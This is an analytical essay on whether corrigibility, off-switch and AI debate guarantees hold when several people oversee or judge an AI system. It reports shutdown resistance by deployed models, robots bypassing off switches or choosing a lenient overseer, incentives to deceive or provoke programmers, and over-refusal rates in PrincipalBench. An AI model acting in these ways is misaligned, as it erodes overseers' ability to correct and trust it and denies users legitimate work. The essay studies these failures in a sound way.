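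For particular beliefs, a weaker condition is enough. The robot will defer if the plans the switch-holder stops are bad for the group on average and the plans she allows are good for it on average. But the original theorem holds for every belief a robot might have, which requires a plan's value to the switch-holder and its value to the group to have the same sign in every possible case. If the signs could differ in even one case, a robot certain it was in that case would bypass the switch.

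Groups more often decide by majority vote or give every member a veto. To test these rules, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share the robot. In one situation, each of them independently gains 1 from the plan with 80% probability and otherwise loses 1. In the other, Ana and Ben each gain or lose 1 with equal odds, independently, and Chloe always gains 4:

| | Equal stakes | Chloe has more at stake |
|---|---|---|
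| Robot acts at once | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Robot waits, Ana alone decides | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Robot waits, anyone can veto | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Robot waits, majority decides | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| Robot waits, group decides by average reward | 0.64 | 1.33 |

When everyone has equal stakes, the majority approves a plan exactly when it would raise the average, so the robot gains by waiting. When Chloe has more at stake, Ana and Ben can outvote her and block a plan that would raise the average, so the robot does better by acting at once. The theorem therefore holds under majority rule only if nobody's stakes are large enough to outweigh the majority's.

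If everyone has a veto, half of the theorem still holds. Waiting is never worse than the robot switching itself off, because a plan that nobody vetoes benefits everyone. But waiting can be much worse than acting, especially in large groups. With ten people and the same 80% odds, someone vetoes the plan 89% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.11 and acting is worth 0.60. Giving everyone a veto protects each person best if the switch works, but it gives a robot that maximises the average benefit a strong incentive to disable the switch.

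Deciding by average reward always keeps the robot deferential, but the group would need to know how much each person gains or loses, which a vote to press or not doesn't reveal. If people reported amounts instead, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Ana, for example, could stop the plan by claiming that she would lose 10. A majority vote between on and off is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preference, but it doesn't always keep the robot deferential.

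Designers could instead change the robot's objective to match the switch. With an odd number of people, a majority presses exactly when the median reward is negative, so the theorem holds under majority rule for a robot that maximises the median reward. Under a veto, someone presses exactly when the lowest reward is negative, so the theorem holds for a robot that maximises the lowest reward. Both results assume that being switched off gives everybody a reward of zero. Changing the objective also changes whom the robot helps. A robot that maximises the median, for example, would ignore whether Chloe gains 4 or 40.

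#### Leaving the rewards uncombined

In the closest published result, Benavoli and colleagues considered one human with several competing utilities. They let the robot reject an option only if another was better according to all the utilities, which avoids combining them. They proved that, if the human is rational, no alternative is better than waiting according to all the utilities. In a later paper, they noted that work on the shutdown problem typically assumes a single utility.

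Acting at once is worth 0 to Ana and 3 to Ben, while waiting is worth 0.5 to her and 1.5 to him. Neither option is better for both, so the same test gives the robot no reason either to bypass the switch or to leave it alone. Whether it bypasses the switch depends on how the designers tell it to choose between options the test can't rank.

### Private information can also stop a robot deferring

Deference can fail with a single rational overseer if the robot knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

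| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best plan is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can raise that average to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't also know. When each has relevant information the other lacks, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), describes a game in which the user's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit, the assistant should always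 wait. If she can see the full number, it should run one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send the user a limited message can also reduce deference.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In one example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to collapse. It can pick up an item as proposed or ask its operator, which lowers the payoff by 100. The operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the pick to be worth +49 and would approve it. Asking would achieve nothing, so the robot goes ahead with the pick, even though its true expected value is −840. The problem disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard.

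These failures come from unshared information, unlike the one involving Ana and Ben. If the file-deleting assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make the right decision every time, the average payoff would rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. But even if everyone knows that the plan is worth −1 to Ana and +3 to Ben, she will still press the switch, and the robot will still do better by its own objective if it bypasses her.

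### Several machines under one overseer

Deference can also fail when one human oversees several machines. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two AI systems each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the joint profit is the average of what each would earn alone, weighted by those shares. Each system expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager makes mistakes at the rate β = 1.

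If the other campaign were off, each system would wait, since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. When both systems are choosing, the only stable outcome in which neither chooses at random is for both to launch without asking. A system that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which the system expects to lose money. If the second system launches, for example, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting.

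Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem doesn't arise if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. A small departure from that sum can be enough to cause it. Suppose each action has an expected value of 0.4 and doing both adds a bonus of 0.15. A system that expects the other to act is then effectively deciding about an action worth 0.55, which is above the limit.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model with two machines. In some cases, a machine became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. Adding machines can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to accept supervision.

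The advertising example depends on the manager's mistakes. If she never made any, she would choose the most profitable combination still available, so neither system could lose by leaving the choice to her, whatever the other system did. The robot bypasses Ana even though she makes no mistakes and it has no other machine to compete with.

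## Does corrigibility need a single person to obey?

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to a human only while it expects to gain from the human's decision. Research on corrigibility aims for a system that accepts correction even when it expects to lose by it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the four criteria described earlier, which become harder to apply if two programmers, Ana and Ben, give opposite orders:

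| Criterion | If Ana and Ben disagree |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | If Ana wants the office-supplies robot to favour paperclips and Ben wants staples, helping one means resisting the other |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | The robot can be honest with both, unless one orders it to lie to the other |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | If Ana has disconnected Ben's off switch, repairing it undoes her change, but the robot can still tell them both |
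| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down | The robot has to resist any change by Ana that would lock Ben out |

Prohibitions mostly carry over to several people, because the robot can refrain from deceiving either Ana or Ben. The duty to assist doesn't carry over, because helping both can require incompatible actions.

Soares and colleagues also gave a formal model of shutdown that avoids most of these conflicts. Its programmers share one button and one utility function, Uₙ, which is their first attempt at writing down their goals. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise maximise Uₙ. Only the last condition depends on anyone's preferences, since the others depend on whether the button is pressed, regardless of how many people can press it.

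Even with one programmer, these conditions are hard to meet by simply rewarding shutdown. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the system, and there is a 50% chance that the programmer will press the button. The system can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmer, but this lowers the value of carrying on to 9.5. If the reward for shutting down is 8, the system gets 9 on average by being honest and 9.35 by deceiving. If the reward is 12, it gets 11 by leaving the programmer alone and 11.75 by provoking the programmer, which raises the chance of a press to 90% and again lowers the value of carrying on to 9.5. Soares and colleagues proved that a low enough reward always creates an incentive to deceive and a high enough one an incentive to provoke, and they found no utility function that met all five conditions.

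### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Nayebi proposed a solution that keeps obedience separate from usefulness and gives it far more weight. In the basic version, a robot has the same three moves as in the off-switch game and can also send the human messages. Its total score is a weighted sum of five components. The weights below are an example that satisfies the conditions of the proof:

| Component | Score | Weight |
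|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 15 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 10 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 8 |
| Caution | 0 if the robot leaves other options open, −1 if it doesn't | 7 |
| Usefulness | The task reward, here between −3 and 3 | 1 |

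To prove that the robot always waits, Nayebi compares the worst that can happen if it waits with the best that can happen if it doesn't. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights and B for the largest possible task reward. The robot always waits if

$$\underbrace{\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - B\alpha_5}_{\text{worst case if it waits}} \;>\; \underbrace{-\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 + B\alpha_5}_{\text{best case if it doesn't}}.$$

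With the example weights, the left side is −3 and the right side is −4. The inequality doesn't include the probability that the human says yes or anyone's opinion of the plan, so the robot waits even if the human decides by tossing a coin.

We can therefore replace the human with a committee without changing the proof. The committee can use any rule that always turns its members' replies into a single "on" or "off", such as a majority vote, a veto for each member or a decision by the chair. The rule must also cover ties and silence, so that the robot still has an instruction when the committee is deadlocked.

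In the earlier example of the overnight run, the robot bypassed Ana because acting was worth 1.5 on average and waiting 1.0. Under Nayebi's scheme, bypassing her would gain 0.5 points for usefulness and lose 30 for deference, so the robot waits.

The theorem has limits even with a single overseer. The robot asks before every action, which could make it slow, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions of this general kind greatly reduce performance. Nayebi's proof for a robot that acts over many steps also needs a discount factor below one half, unless designers limit the rewards in some other way. With that discount factor, the robot would value a reward less than half as much if it came one step later.

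Disagreement also causes a problem if the robot must learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proved that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the errors in learning and planning. With the example weights and perfect planning, the constant is about 9.3, so with a learning error of 0.001, the probability of a failure is at most about 0.9%. But the proof uses the largest error in any situation. If raters consistently disagree about whether some message is true, and the robot learns the wrong side's answer, its total score for that message is off by 16. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

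### Whom does obedience benefit?

Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than human morality. That description fits the deference theorem, which doesn't depend on anybody's values, but it fits less well with a companion theorem about whether the human benefits.

Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. In one of Nayebi's examples, a plan is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything, so the robot obeys perfectly and the result is −2. To rule this out, the theorem on net benefit assumes a *vigilant* overseer, who switches the robot off whenever they expect the plan to be worse than shutdown. It also assumes that shutdown isn't harmful on average. The expected benefit is then at least zero, because the overseer allows the plan only when they expect it to be at least as good as shutdown. The theorem relies on a result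 about shutdown from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023).

"Worse" here means worse according to one utility function. If a plan is worth +1 to Ana and −3 to Ben, and Ana is the vigilant overseer, she approves it. The theorem still holds for Ana, but Ben loses 3 even though the robot is corrigible in every respect. A majority vote would protect the majority in the same way, but not the minority.

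If Ana and Ben can each stop the plan, the guarantee extends to both of them, provided that they have the same information. A plan then goes ahead only if both expect to do at least as well as under shutdown. If their information differs, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and only Ben knows which one is real:

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +2 | −1 |
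| Case 2 | −1 | +1 |

Ana expects to gain 0.5 from the plan, so she approves it. Ben stops the plan in case 1 and allows it in case 2, so it goes ahead only when it harms Ana. She loses 0.5 on average, even though she is vigilant and has a veto. She could avoid the loss by treating Ben's approval as evidence that the plan will harm her, or the robot could tell her which case holds, if it has that information. Nayebi's robot has to send true messages, but it doesn't have to volunteer all the information it has.

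### Stopping is easier to share than steering

The rule "any overseer may stop it" always gives a definite result. If Ana says stop and Ben says continue, the robot stops, regardless of who spoke first. Two requests to stop never conflict, since both lead to the same state. The rule "do what any overseer says" gives no definite result when Ana orders 90 paperclips, Ben orders 90 staples and the robot can make only 90 items.

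This is still an aggregation rule, and it favours people who want less done. It also works only if orders to stop take priority over orders to continue, and AI systems don't always treat them that way. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, then told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt asking them to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

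The models had an order to finish the problems but, at first, no clear order to accept shutdown, so the results may reflect confusion about priorities more than self-preservation. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Both experiments used the same simple task, with nothing harmful at stake.

If anyone can stop a system, one person can block everybody else. If 100 people each independently stop it by mistake on 1% of days, it will be off on 63% of days. If stopping it takes two people, the figure falls to 26%, and if it takes three, to 8%. The deference theorem holds for all these thresholds. But if stopping the system takes more than one person, someone whom a plan would harm can't stop it alone. Letting one person stop the system also gives that person bargaining power. Ben, for example, could threaten to stop the robot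 every morning until Ana agrees to more staples.

Restarting raises the same problem in reverse. If anyone can restart the robot, Ben can undo Ana's shutdown within seconds, but if restarting needs everyone's consent, one person can keep it off for good.

Stopping isn't always a single, harmless action either. Soares and colleagues conceded that defining safe shutdown is a difficult problem in its own right. If a surgical robot is halfway through an operation, Ana and Ben may agree that it should stop but give it contradictory instructions, with Ana telling it to freeze and Ben telling it to close the wound first.

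### Choosing whom to ask

Nayebi's theorem guarantees that the robot asks the human, but it doesn't determine whom the robot asks when it can choose among several humans. The model doesn't include this choice, but it is easy to add. In the overnight run, asking Ana is worth 1.0 on average, while asking Ben is worth 1.5 because he always approves. Both options count fully as waiting and neither disables a switch, so the robot's choice depends only on usefulness, the lowest-ranked component, and it will always ask Ben.

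Designers can close this gap by requiring the robot to ask everyone on a fixed list, but they then have to decide whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, the robot may have an incentive to ask when Ana is asleep. If it counts as refusal, one person on holiday can halt all work.

The robot's choice of message creates a subtler version of the problem. Once the robot has satisfied the four higher-ranked components, it picks the true message that leads to the most useful result, given how people will respond. With a committee that votes by majority, this could mean giving the undecided member whichever true facts favour the plan. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on the caution component to limit the damage. Whether this works depends on how designers measure caution. If only one message has the smallest possible impact,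 the robot can't choose between messages to sway the vote.

### Can a team be a principal?

Some researchers want corrigibility to cover all of a system's behaviour, not just shutdown. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training AI models whose single overriding goal is to empower a designated human principal to guide, correct and control them. Any other good behaviour would come from the principal's instructions. If told to throw away all the food in a pantry, such a system should not donate the unexpired cans to a food bank, because that would be pursuing a goal of its own. Potham and Harms hope that the goal will reinforce itself, since a system that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so.

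A single target makes the choice of principal especially important. If Ana is the principal, the system's purpose is to help her gain full control at Ben's expense. If both are principals, increasing Ana's power to redirect the system can reduce Ben's, and the goal has no definite meaning until someone decides how to combine the two. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms describes the principal as a human "or group of humans" in charge, but he has also listed as an open question whether a team can be one. Potham and Harms leave team oversight to future research. They give models a new word, "anapartistic", in place of "corrigible", partly because models associate "corrigible" with balancing the concerns of several stakeholders, which Potham and Harms consider a distraction.

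One approach compares a team with a single person over time, since even one person can be seen as a series of principals whose commands the system has to combine. A person who asks for tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday has given conflicting commands, and a corrigible system should normally follow the later one. But it can't ignore earlier commands altogether, because every command is already slightly old when it arrives, and a request on Monday to keep the house clean may still apply on Tuesday.

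Applying the same rule to a team gives strange results. Suppose five people choose in turn between actions A and B, and their answers are A, A, A, A, B. A system that follows the latest command does B, against the wishes of four of the five. If they had answered in the opposite order, it would have done A. The obvious repair is to count the five answers as a single vote and let later votes override earlier ones, but somebody then has to define when a vote opens and closes.

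The repair also assumes that the team's successive decisions are as coherent as one person's. They aren't when majority preferences form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's do for the three necklace answers. A majority would pass a motion to switch from the long answer to the question, then one to switch from the question to the short answer, and then one to switch from the short answer back to the long one. Each vote is fair and nobody changes their mind, but the system's orders depend on who proposed the last motion. That motion is therefore not even the limited evidence of a considered view that one person's latest command would be. A yes-or-no vote on whether to stop avoids this problem.

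### How deployed systems rank their principals

Companies whose models take instructions from many people have mostly answered the question by ranking those people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Third parties are different because their interests matter but their instructions don't count in the same way. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the resulting "principal hierarchy", which ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude), then users.

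The constitution also treats stopping Claude differently from steering it. It asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident that they are wrong. But it rejects blind obedience, including to Anthropic. Not undermining such checks is close to the part of corrigibility that is easiest to extend to several people, although somebody has to decide who is appropriately sanctioned. Nayebi's proof doesn't cover the constitution's approach, because the constitution asks Claude to weigh most of its priorities together in an overall judgement, while the proof requires that no amount of usefulness can outweigh deference.

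OpenAI has used a more explicit ranking, which it calls the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and each has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should prioritise the one with the higher level. The *Model Spec* (2025) makes exceptions for certain harmful requests, which the model should refuse or answer in a safer form. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

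When parties at different levels disagree, a ranking works much like having a single principal. The highest-ranked party that has given an instruction decides, which is one of Gibbard's one-person choices, so nobody gains by misreporting what they want. But people at the same level may still disagree. If Ana and Ben are both users of a shared assistant, and she asks it to book the morning flight while he asks for the evening one, the rule that developers outrank users doesn't determine which flight to book.

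An earlier version of OpenAI's document did have a rule for conflicts within a level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later instructions override earlier ones. Preferring later instructions is sensible when one user changes their mind. In a shared conversation, it has the same flaw as the five-person vote, because Ana and Ben can each win by speaking last. An operator could settle this dispute by ranking Ana above Ben, but only a complete ranking of individuals would settle every dispute between people. The top level is occupied by a whole company, which counts as one principal only if it resolves its own disagreements first.

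### Do models know whose side they are on?

A ranking also requires a model to recognise who its principal is. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, 75 tasks in which a model represents one person while talking to somebody with different interests. In one task, the model is selling a used car for $15,000, and the owner has told it not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. A model can fail by revealing the secret, giving in to pressure or signalling that the owner is desperate to sell. It can also fail by refusing the owner's reasonable requests, such as a summary of her notes.

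Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the tasks under three different prompts, and repeated the test five times. Failure rates fell into distinct groups:

| Models | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Sonnet, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-v3.1 | 5.5% to 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

The three worst models revealed their principals' secrets in only 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine best, but they refused legitimate requests in 67%, compared with 14%. The gap between the groups remained on 24 new tasks.

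One of the prompts told models to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, which sometimes led them to mistake the principal for the stranger. In a separate set of 12 tasks designed to catch this mistake, it happened nine times, but only three times when Li and Shi labelled each message with who the model was talking to. Some failures of loyalty therefore happen because the model misidentifies its principal, and a clear label can reduce them.

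Li and Shi didn't compare these models' refusals with their behaviour in ordinary conversations, so the three worst may have been cautious in general. The other party was always an AI model, and people might be more persuasive. The tasks also pit one principal against an outsider, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what a model does when two principals of equal rank disagree.

### The verdict on corrigibility

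Corrigibility can work with several overseers, but the system needs a single answer from them. Any rule that combines their replies into one preserves the guarantee that the system will wait and accept shutdown, as long as the system can't choose whom to ask. The guarantee of net benefit is weaker, because it protects only the people whose interests determine whether the system is shut down. It can protect everyone if each person has a veto and the same information, but this risks constant deadlock.

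The broader guarantee that a system will follow its principals' directions is undefined when those directions conflict, unless someone specifies a rule for combining them. Ranking the principals resolves conflicts between principals of different ranks. Following the latest instruction resolves conflicts between principals of the same rank, but the result then depends on who happened to speak last.

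## Do the theorems about debate hold for more than one judge?

A committee can decide whether to stop a machine by voting on one question. Debate is harder for a committee to judge by vote because it replaces one difficult question with many easier ones, and votes on the easier questions can lead to an answer that most members reject.

In the basic game described by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. That system wins and the other loses. For example, when asked where someone should go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each system has an incentive to raise the objection that matters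 most, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

### One judge who makes no mistakes

In the main theorem, as mentioned earlier, a one-bit function H stands in for the judge. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can settle few hard questions alone. If one system can offer an argument x, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" If the other system can reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x that H accepts whatever the reply?" Further rounds give

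$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots).$$

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind, with polynomially many rounds. The system arguing for "yes" has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, so if both systems play optimally, the one arguing for the right answer wins.

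Suppose a system claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true count is 78,498. It must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

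Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem treats judges as "limited but free of error". For a claim about primes, that is the only premise about the judge that matters, since error-free judges would all agree. But suppose the claim is about how many of a chatbot's million answers are helpful, the debate narrows to one answer, and two judges, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether that answer is helpful.

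The proof still works if a panel votes, because a majority vote of three people turns a transcript into one bit, just as H does, and so gives the debaters a defined goal. But the debate now finds the number of answers that a majority considers helpful. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each consider two-thirds of the answers helpful, and exactly two of them consider each answer helpful, the debate will count all million answers as helpful, even though none of the three believes that they all are.

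### Human judgement as an oracle

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the method of splitting a claim in half fails if the steps involve chance. A dishonest system could choose outcomes for those steps that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. It models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a yes-or-no question and returns an answer, possibly at random. Each answer is independent of the others, even when the same question comes up twice. The task is a set of instructions, M, that would consult the oracle many times. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One instruction is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which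 requires judgement. The correct answer is "yes" if M accepts more than two-thirds of the time and "no" if it accepts less than one-third of the time. Debate should find this answer without people having to judge every step.

One system, the proponent, works through the instructions and at each step states the probability that the next result will be "yes". The two systems then generate a random number that neither can control, and use it to draw a "yes" with that probability. The other system, the critic, can dispute any of these probabilities. If it never does, the final result stands. If it does, the debate stops and the verifier asks the oracle that one question many times. The proponent wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to the probability it stated. In the caffeine example, the proponent might give a three-quarters chance that a human would find a flaw in some study,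 and the verifier would check whether about three-quarters of raters do.

A dishonest proponent could shift every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over a long task these shifts could change the result. The theorem therefore has a *Lipschitz condition*, which requires that M's chance of accepting change by at most Kδ when the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ. If M picks one of a contract's 100 clauses at random and asks whether it is acceptable, K is about 1. If M instead requires approval of all 100 clauses, lowering each clause's approval rate from 100% to 99% lowers the contract's chance of passing from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63.

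Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the majority outcome more reliable. The number of human answers grows with K² but not with the length of the task. The constants are large, though. When K is 1, the verifier in the proof collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the number of human answers grows than about how many a practical debate would need.

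### A crowd is an oracle too

The proof doesn't depend on why the oracle's answers vary. If the verifier sends each question z to a randomly chosen member of a group of n people, the answer is "yes" with probability

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(z),$$

where pᵢ(z) is how often person i would say "yes". Separate random draws make the answers independent. A crowd is therefore an oracle of the required kind, and the theorem survives, provided that the two systems can predict how the whole crowd would divide. A crowd even fits the model better than one person does, because nobody can give millions of independent answers to the same question.

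Replacing the single judge with a crowd changes what the debate shows, from what M would output if one person answered every question to what M would output if a different stranger answered each one.

Suppose M queries human judges on whether each of two similar summaries is long enough, and accepts if the answers match. Half the crowd says "no" to both, and the other half says "yes" to both. M would accept if any one judge answered both questions. But if two randomly chosen judges answer one question each, their answers match only half the time, and the theorem gives no guarantee when M's chance of accepting is between one-third and two-thirds.

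The result is worse with three summaries. Three random judges all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is below one-third. The correct answer for this crowd is therefore "no", even though every person in it, judging alone, would say "yes". The theorem guarantees that a system arguing honestly for "no" will win at least 60% of the time.

For two summaries, we can calculate exactly how much the change of judge matters. Person i's answers match with probability 1 − pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(2) + 2pᵢ(1)pᵢ(2). Averaging this over everyone and subtracting the crowd's result leaves

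$$\text{one random judge for both} - \text{a new judge for each} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_i(1),\,p_i(2)\big).$$

The covariance is zero if everyone has the same probabilities and their answers differ only by noise. In the two-camp example it is 1/4, which accounts for the whole gap between 100% and 50%. The single-principal assumption matters here because drawing a new judge for each question discards the connections between one person's answers.

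Keeping the same judge throughout would preserve those connections. The verifier could pick a person at random and tell both systems who it is, so that they can predict that person's answers. The theorem applies to each debate separately, and the share of debates that end in "yes" would approach the share of people who would say "yes". This requires a separate debate for each judge, and it works best for people with firm views, because the version of the theorem for an oracle that never varies needs only one answer to the disputed question.

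### Majorities that contradict themselves

Designers could put each question to a panel and use the majority's answer instead of choosing judges at random. The oracle's answer to each question would then be fixed, but its answers to different questions may be inconsistent with each other.

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if the contract forbade some action and the defendant did it:

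| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the *discursive dilemma*, or doctrinal paradox.

In a debate before this panel, the proponent argues that the defendant is liable and the critic has to dispute one of the premises. Whichever it chooses, the panel upholds that premise by two votes to one, and the proponent wins. If each judge had heard the debate alone, the critic would have won two of the three by disputing whichever premise that judge rejects. The outcome depends entirely on how the judges take part:

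| Procedure | Chance of finding the defendant liable |
|---|---|
| One random judge decides both premises | 33% |
| A new random judge decides each premise | 44% |
| The majority decides each premise | 100% |
| The majority decides the conclusion | 0% |

A larger panel doesn't help, because 3,000 people who divide in the same proportions produce the same majorities. A cleverer voting rule doesn't help either. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can always produce consistent collective judgements if it allows people to hold any consistent views, gives everybody equal influence, and treats every proposition in the same way.

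*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a condition, much like single-peaked preferences, under which majority views are consistent. Suppose we can line up an odd number of judges so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the debate in effect has a single judge again. We can't line up Ana, Ben and Chloe this way.

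#### Why debate protocols need consistent answers

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make the need for consistency explicit in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the proponent divides a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic picks one at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until a human can judge it directly. (The last round of an earlier protocol, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also relies on a human-judgement oracle.) The 2026 theorem requires a rule, agreed by everyone in advance, under which correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the claim.

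If "correct" means "what the majority thinks", the contract case violates this condition. The panel rejects the claim if it votes on it directly but accepts it if it votes on the premises. A system that decides how far to divide a claim could therefore influence the verdict without making a false statement.

The protocol has a rule against fragile arguments, which might seem to help. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If the proponent says that 50 do, one bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The proponent therefore loses for offering a fragile argument. If the proponent says that 66 do, about a quarter of them must be bad for the claim to be false, so checking one at random exposes a false claim about one time in four.

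But an argument can be very robust for a panel and still lead to an answer that most of its members think is wrong. Suppose 60% of people believe the claim because each thinks that 50 of the 99 papers support it, though they choose different papers, and the other 40% think that none do. If the choices are spread evenly, only about 30% of people back each paper. The panel therefore rejects all 99 papers, and its answer would change only if it reversed its verdict on 50 of them. By the measure that Li and colleagues use, this argument is about half as sensitive as the acceptable argument with 66 papers.

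### What a majority vote can repair

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than a single judge, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports later experiments with panels of three to seven judges.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recommend majority answers for another purpose, which is to make computations *robust*. A computation is robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. They show that one AI system can convince a verifier of such a result without an opponent, because the verifier can check a small sample of the answers. If at least 1% of the answers would have to be false to change the result, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding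 a false one. They suggest that designers can make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

A majority vote is good at reducing noise. If each person answers correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of 11 is right 98.8% of the time. But if 60% of people share the same misunderstanding, a random panel of 11 is wrong 75% of the time and a panel of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. A majority vote also doesn't resolve the discursive dilemma, since no individual's answers vary in the contract case.

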